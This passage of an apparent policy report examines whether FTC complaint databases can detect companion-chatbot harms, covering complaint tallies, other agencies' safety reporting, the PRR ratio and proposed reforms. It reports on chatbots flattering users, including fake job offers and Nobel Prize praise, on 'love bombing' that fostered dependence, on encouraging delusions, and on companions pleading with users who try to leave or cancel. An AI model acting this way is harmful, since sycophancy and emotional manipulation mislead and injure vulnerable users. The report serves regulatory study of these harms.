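| Privacy, accuracy, offensive content, other or unclear | 66 | 36% |

Another reader might classify several entries differently, because the released file cuts off long lines and some people wrote only a sentence. The three sets also overlap, so adding their totals would count some people twice. The Utah mother's complaint, for example, appears in both *WIRED*'s set and Gizmodo's. All three sets end in the summer of 2025, before most of the state lawsuits, and no news outlet appears to have published a later set.

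Five of the 16 psychological harm entries use the same template to protest OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. One user reported shaking uncontrollably, being unable to eat solid food, and needing a psychiatrist to adjust their medication. This is evidence of strong attachment, but the complaint was about losing the chatbot, not about it being too affectionate. The same user said GPT-4o had been helping them recover, which a company could cite as a benefit, while a regulator could cite the shaking as a sign of dependence.

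The clearest description of emotional escalation in the file comes from someone who accused several AI systems, including Anthropic's, of "love bombing followed by intermittent reinforcement". The person said they could not overcome the resulting dependency and that their young children had seen them break down. They also suspected that humans were directing the chatbots.

No readable entry describes a companion chatbot pleading with a user who says goodbye. This is only weak evidence that such pleading is harmless, because the four companies in the file run none of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited.

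The count probably misses some harm from flattery, because people who believed the flattery may complain about fraud instead. One man reported that ChatGPT spent three months convincing him that technology companies wanted to hire him. It allegedly wrote him two fake job offers, one for $122,000 a year, and encouraged him to show them to his wife. Another person demanded $21,445 from xAI, partly because its chatbot Grok had said their invention deserved a Nobel Prize. Both count as accuracy complaints under the rule above, although sycophancy may have caused the losses.

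### How other agencies find dangerous products

Some other federal agencies collect more useful reports, partly because companies have to contribute.

| System | Who reports | What companies must do | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC's Consumer Sentinel | Consumers, agencies and some businesses | Nothing | Totals by category, and individual reports only through record requests |
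| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug side effects | Patients, clinicians and manufacturers | Report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days | Coded data on each case |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission, SaferProducts.gov | Consumers, clinicians and others | Tell the agency about possible serious hazards, generally within 24 hours | Individual reports, with the company's comments |
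| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, vehicle defects | Vehicle owners | Regularly submit data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims | Individual complaints |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Customers of financial companies | Respond to each complaint, usually within 15 days | Individual complaints, with the customer's story if they agree |

Complaint databases for drugs, cars and financial products would catch a companion chatbot's harms only by chance, because a chatbot is not normally any of these. But the history of these databases shows when reports work as a safety signal.

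The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run a reporting system for vaccines. By July 1999, it had received 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded in on itself after they got RotaShield, a new vaccine against a stomach virus. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then. The condition normally affects about 51 in 100,000 infants a year, so around 15 babies would have developed it within a week of a dose by chance alone.

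Fifteen reports still worried officials, who knew that doctors don't report every case and that most of these babies had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while researchers compared infants who had received it with infants who hadn't. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, and studies put the risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

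The reports worked because doctors could recognize the condition, it appeared soon after the dose, and officials knew how many doses had been given and how often the condition normally occurred. Only a chatbot's company knows how many people use it and for how long. A psychotic episode may follow months of conversation, and a doctor may never ask the patient about chatbots.

Regulators can miss a defect even when their complaint database contains the evidence, as happened with the General Motors ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars, the switch could slip out of position during driving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Over about 11 years, the highway safety agency received more than 260 complaints about these cars shutting off on the road. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why the cars' airbags had failed to inflate, citing 29 complaints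 and four fatal crashes. A review panel saw no clear trend and declined, partly because the cars didn't stand out much from comparable models.

GM finally began to recall the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The agency had treated the stalling and the airbag failures as separate problems. A Wisconsin state trooper had connected them in a 2007 crash report that the agency had on file, but its staff didn't follow up.

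The FTC could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot. A subscriber might report an unwanted charge, a student might report being unable to stop chatting, and a parent might report a child's breakdown. If the FTC files these under billing, internet services and miscellaneous, nobody may notice that all three involve the same chatbot. The five-year limit makes the pattern even harder to notice when harms emerge slowly. Under the same rule, the highway safety agency would have deleted more than half of the period's complaints about GM's cars by the time of the recall.

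### How to tell whether a harm stands out

Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare reports about it with reports about other drugs. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

For a given chatbot, a is the number of reports that describe psychological harm from it, and b is the number of all other reports about it. The corresponding counts for all the other chatbots in the database are c and d.

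Suppose 40 of the FTC's 200 reports about a companion app describe psychological harm, as do 300 of its 10,000 reports about other chatbots. That is 20 percent of the app's reports and 3 percent of the others, a ratio of 6.7. This example easily meets the criteria for a signal that British researchers suggested when they introduced the method for drugs in 2001: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test suggesting that chance is an unlikely explanation.

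The ratio depends on both what the product does and why people complain. The hypothetical app harms the same number of people in every row of the next table.

| What changes | Harm reports about the app | Its other reports | Harm share | PRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 160 | 20% | 6.7 |
| A billing error leads to 600 more complaints | 40 | 760 | 5% | 1.7 |
| A news story prompts 60 more people to report past harm | 100 | 160 | 38% | 12.8 |
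| The FTC finds that 20 of the harm reports are copies | 20 | 160 | 11% | 3.7 |

A surge in billing complaints could therefore hide a psychological danger by pushing its ratio below 2. This is a realistic risk for chatbots, because billing and service complaints are the largest group in the FedScoop file.

An app can have a PRR of 6.7 without being 6.7 times as dangerous as its competitors, because its users may have fewer other things to complain about. Investigators can use the ratio to decide what to examine, but they still need the number of users to estimate the risk.

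The FTC can't calculate this ratio from its published categories, because none of them covers psychological harm from chatbots. But investigators can search the text of the reports and schedule searches to repeat automatically in Sentinel. Software could also apply the same counting rule to every report about a chatbot. The FTC may already use software to sort reports, since a few entries in the released file have tags such as "MLPredictedPSC", which probably refers to a product code predicted by machine learning.

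### Where the chatbot complaints fall short

Complaint totals mean little without the number of people who use the product. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published complaints about it. The seven severe cases that *WIRED* found amount to one for every 100 million of those users. If a companion app with 50,000 users had seven such complaints, that would be about one for every 7,000 users, a far more worrying rate.

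Most people who suffer harm never report it. In its testimony, the FTC cites research showing that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government agency. At that rate, seven complaints would represent about 146 people. If only one in 10,000 people harmed by a chatbot complains, the same seven complaints would represent 70,000 people. Neither figure is an estimate of the harm, because nobody knows the true reporting rate and the seven accounts may not all be accurate.

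People probably report emotional harm at a lower rate than fraud. Fraud victims usually discover that they have lost money, but a user who loves a companion chatbot has no reason to report it, and one who has recovered may feel ashamed. Many people probably don't think to report a mental health crisis to the FTC, though the Utah mother did after she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI.

News coverage can change who complains and what they complain about. One person who demanded that the government shut down Grok relied on articles in *The Atlantic* and *Rolling Stone* about its antisemitic posts. Another, in a dispute with OpenAI's customer support, cited a news report about a man who poisoned himself after following ChatGPT's advice. Both may have had good reason to be angry, but they were repeating incidents the FTC could have read about in the same articles.

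Analysts can also blame a cluster of complaints on the wrong cause. Three of the complaints that Gizmodo reprinted date from April 2025, the month OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The update could not have caused two of the incidents unless OpenAI had already been testing it on those users. The Pennsylvania complaint concerns conversations on April 3 to 5, and the Washington one concerns April 11, while OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25.

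The category labels make patterns harder to find. Many entries in the FedScoop file are labeled "Other-Other", including a complaint about a missing image upload feature, one about Grok's antisemitism and the one that described "love bombing". An official who searched by that label would find these complaints mixed with thousands of unrelated reports.

Duplicates are also common. Two complaints about DeepSeek are nearly identical, as are two about Ani, a sexualized character in the Grok app. The five complaints based on the GPT-4o template are harder to interpret. The people who filed them added different details and may each have been upset, so the complaints could be evidence of five injuries. But they were part of a campaign, so they shouldn't be treated as five people independently noticing the same problem.

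Chatbots also make it easier to write complaints. One entry begins, "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint," which looks like a line left over from a chatbot's reply. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold increase in CFPB complaints by September 2026 to ordinary people filing with AI's help. If that explanation is even partly right, a rise in complaints about chatbots may not mean that chatbots have become more harmful.

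### When the complaint itself may reflect a delusion

Some complainants may have been delusional when they wrote to the FTC. One person in the FedScoop file accused OpenAI of using them in a secret psychological experiment and said the chatbot had confessed to it. In Gizmodo's set, a user from North Carolina said OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint". An official would be tempted to discard such reports.

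Dismissing complaints because they contain false claims would be a mistake if the FTC is looking for delusions that chatbots encourage. If someone complains that ChatGPT told them about a secret OpenAI experiment, the experiment may well not have happened, but ChatGPT could still have said it did, and the chat log would show whether it had. A false belief in a complaint may even be the injury that the FTC should investigate. But the complaint can't show where the belief came from, since the person may have held it before using a chatbot.

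People who are still delusional may not mention a chatbot's role. Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter who is suing OpenAI, contacted the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them of what was coming while he still believed in his discovery, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. If he had written to the FTC that week, he would presumably have reported a threat to encryption, and the agency might have filed it under cyber threats. He could not have reported ChatGPT until he stopped believing in the discovery.

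An investigator should record a complainant's beliefs separately from their account of what the chatbot wrote, then ask for the conversation. Relatives may notice a change that the user doesn't, so their reports can help, but they can also misjudge what happened, especially if they have seen only a few messages.

### What complaints can add to a case

Complaints are useful for deciding what to test. If several people say that a companion chatbot becomes possessive after a few weeks, a regulator can run long test conversations to see whether it does. Complaints also help investigators find witnesses, who may have kept evidence that the company has deleted. The person who accused OpenAI of a secret experiment offered almost 5,000 screenshots.

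Complaints in a database can help show that a company had notice of a problem, but only if the company knew about them. The CFPB and the product safety commission forward complaints to companies. Consumer Sentinel is open only to law enforcement, so a chatbot company can truthfully say it never saw the reports there. A regulator should therefore look for people who also complained to the company. One user told OpenAI that ChatGPT was using "psychological hooks", and says OpenAI blamed the model's tendency to make things up. The company's inbox is likely to contain many more such messages, as Epic's did when an employee counted support requests that mentioned suicide.

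Complaints can't show how common a harm is or prove that a chatbot caused it. Doing either would take experiments, company records or clinical reviews. The FTC also shouldn't conclude from a small number of complaints that a chatbot is safe.

Complaints are more likely to expose Case C, the companion that pleads with someone canceling a paid plan, than the other two hypothetical chatbots. The user has lost money and knows it, and the FTC already has a category for trouble canceling an online account. Few people will write to the government about Case A, where a plea when they say goodbye delays them by half a minute. In Case B, the user may complain only after a breakdown, if at all. Complaint databases are therefore best at finding the chatbot harm that regulators can already prove most easily, and they are likely to miss gradual harm, which could be the most serious.

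### How to get better reports

The FTC could most easily improve Sentinel by adding a separate code for psychological harm from a chatbot, as it already revised the database's categories in October 2024. A new code would make old and new totals hard to compare, and publicity about it would probably bring in more complaints. The FTC should therefore treat the first year's total as a baseline rather than as evidence of an epidemic.

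The online form could also ask a few specific questions when someone selects that code:

- Which app, character and version did the person use, and on what dates?
- How old is the user, and how many hours a day did they spend on the app?
- Did the chatbot discourage them from leaving, canceling or talking to other people?
- Did they lose money or sleep, miss work or need medical care?
- Have they saved the conversation, and have they complained to the company?

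The answers would help the FTC remove duplicates, check whether a harm came before or after an update, and separate emotional escalation from other failures. They would also help investigators find the tangible injuries that an unfairness case requires. Most of these questions should be optional, since a person in distress may give up on a long form.

Doctors and therapists would be a valuable new source because they can describe symptoms and often know the patient's history. The winter issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that Sentinel added 70 data sources in 2025, but none of the four types it lists is health care. Most of the contributors welcomed in the spring 2026 issue were courts, sheriffs, banks and public agencies.

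The FTC offers federal courts specialized links for reporting jury duty scams. It could offer hospitals, psychiatric clinics and crisis lines similar links for reporting chatbots, though clinicians would have to leave out names or get the patient's permission. Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle already link to the FTC's reporting site, and a chatbot company could do the same, which would have helped the Utah mother.

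Even with voluntary reports, the FTC would still not know how many people use a chatbot. Congress could require large chatbot companies to report that number every quarter, along with how many people had complained of psychological harm and any deaths or hospital stays the company knew about. Carmakers submit similar data. But a company that looks carefully for harm will find more of it, so regulators would have to avoid punishing diligent companies for reporting higher totals.

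Some existing laws require limited safety reporting. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will help spot sudden changes, but it doesn't measure injuries, pleading by chatbots, or users' dependence. Another California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and lets the public report them too. It mainly addresses catastrophic dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model, so it would probably not cover a user's breakdown.

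The European Union's AI Act is broader in one respect. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". A psychotic episode could qualify. But the company would report it only if it learned about the episode and accepted that its model contributed to it, and the duty doesn't apply to a small companion app that uses somebody else's model.

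Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of harm in one place, which makes it easier to notice similar experiences in different countries. But they rely heavily on news stories, so they are no better than complaints at showing how common a harm is.

Researchers could use a sample of hospitals to estimate how often people arrive in crisis after heavy chatbot use. The product safety commission has long estimated injuries nationwide using emergency department records from a sample of about 100 hospitals. A similar sample of psychiatric emergency departments could ask every patient about recent chatbot use, including those who don't blame a chatbot. Researchers could then see whether the number of such cases rises after a particular update. The results wouldn't depend on who decided to complain, though researchers would still have to work out how many patients would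 have become ill anyway.
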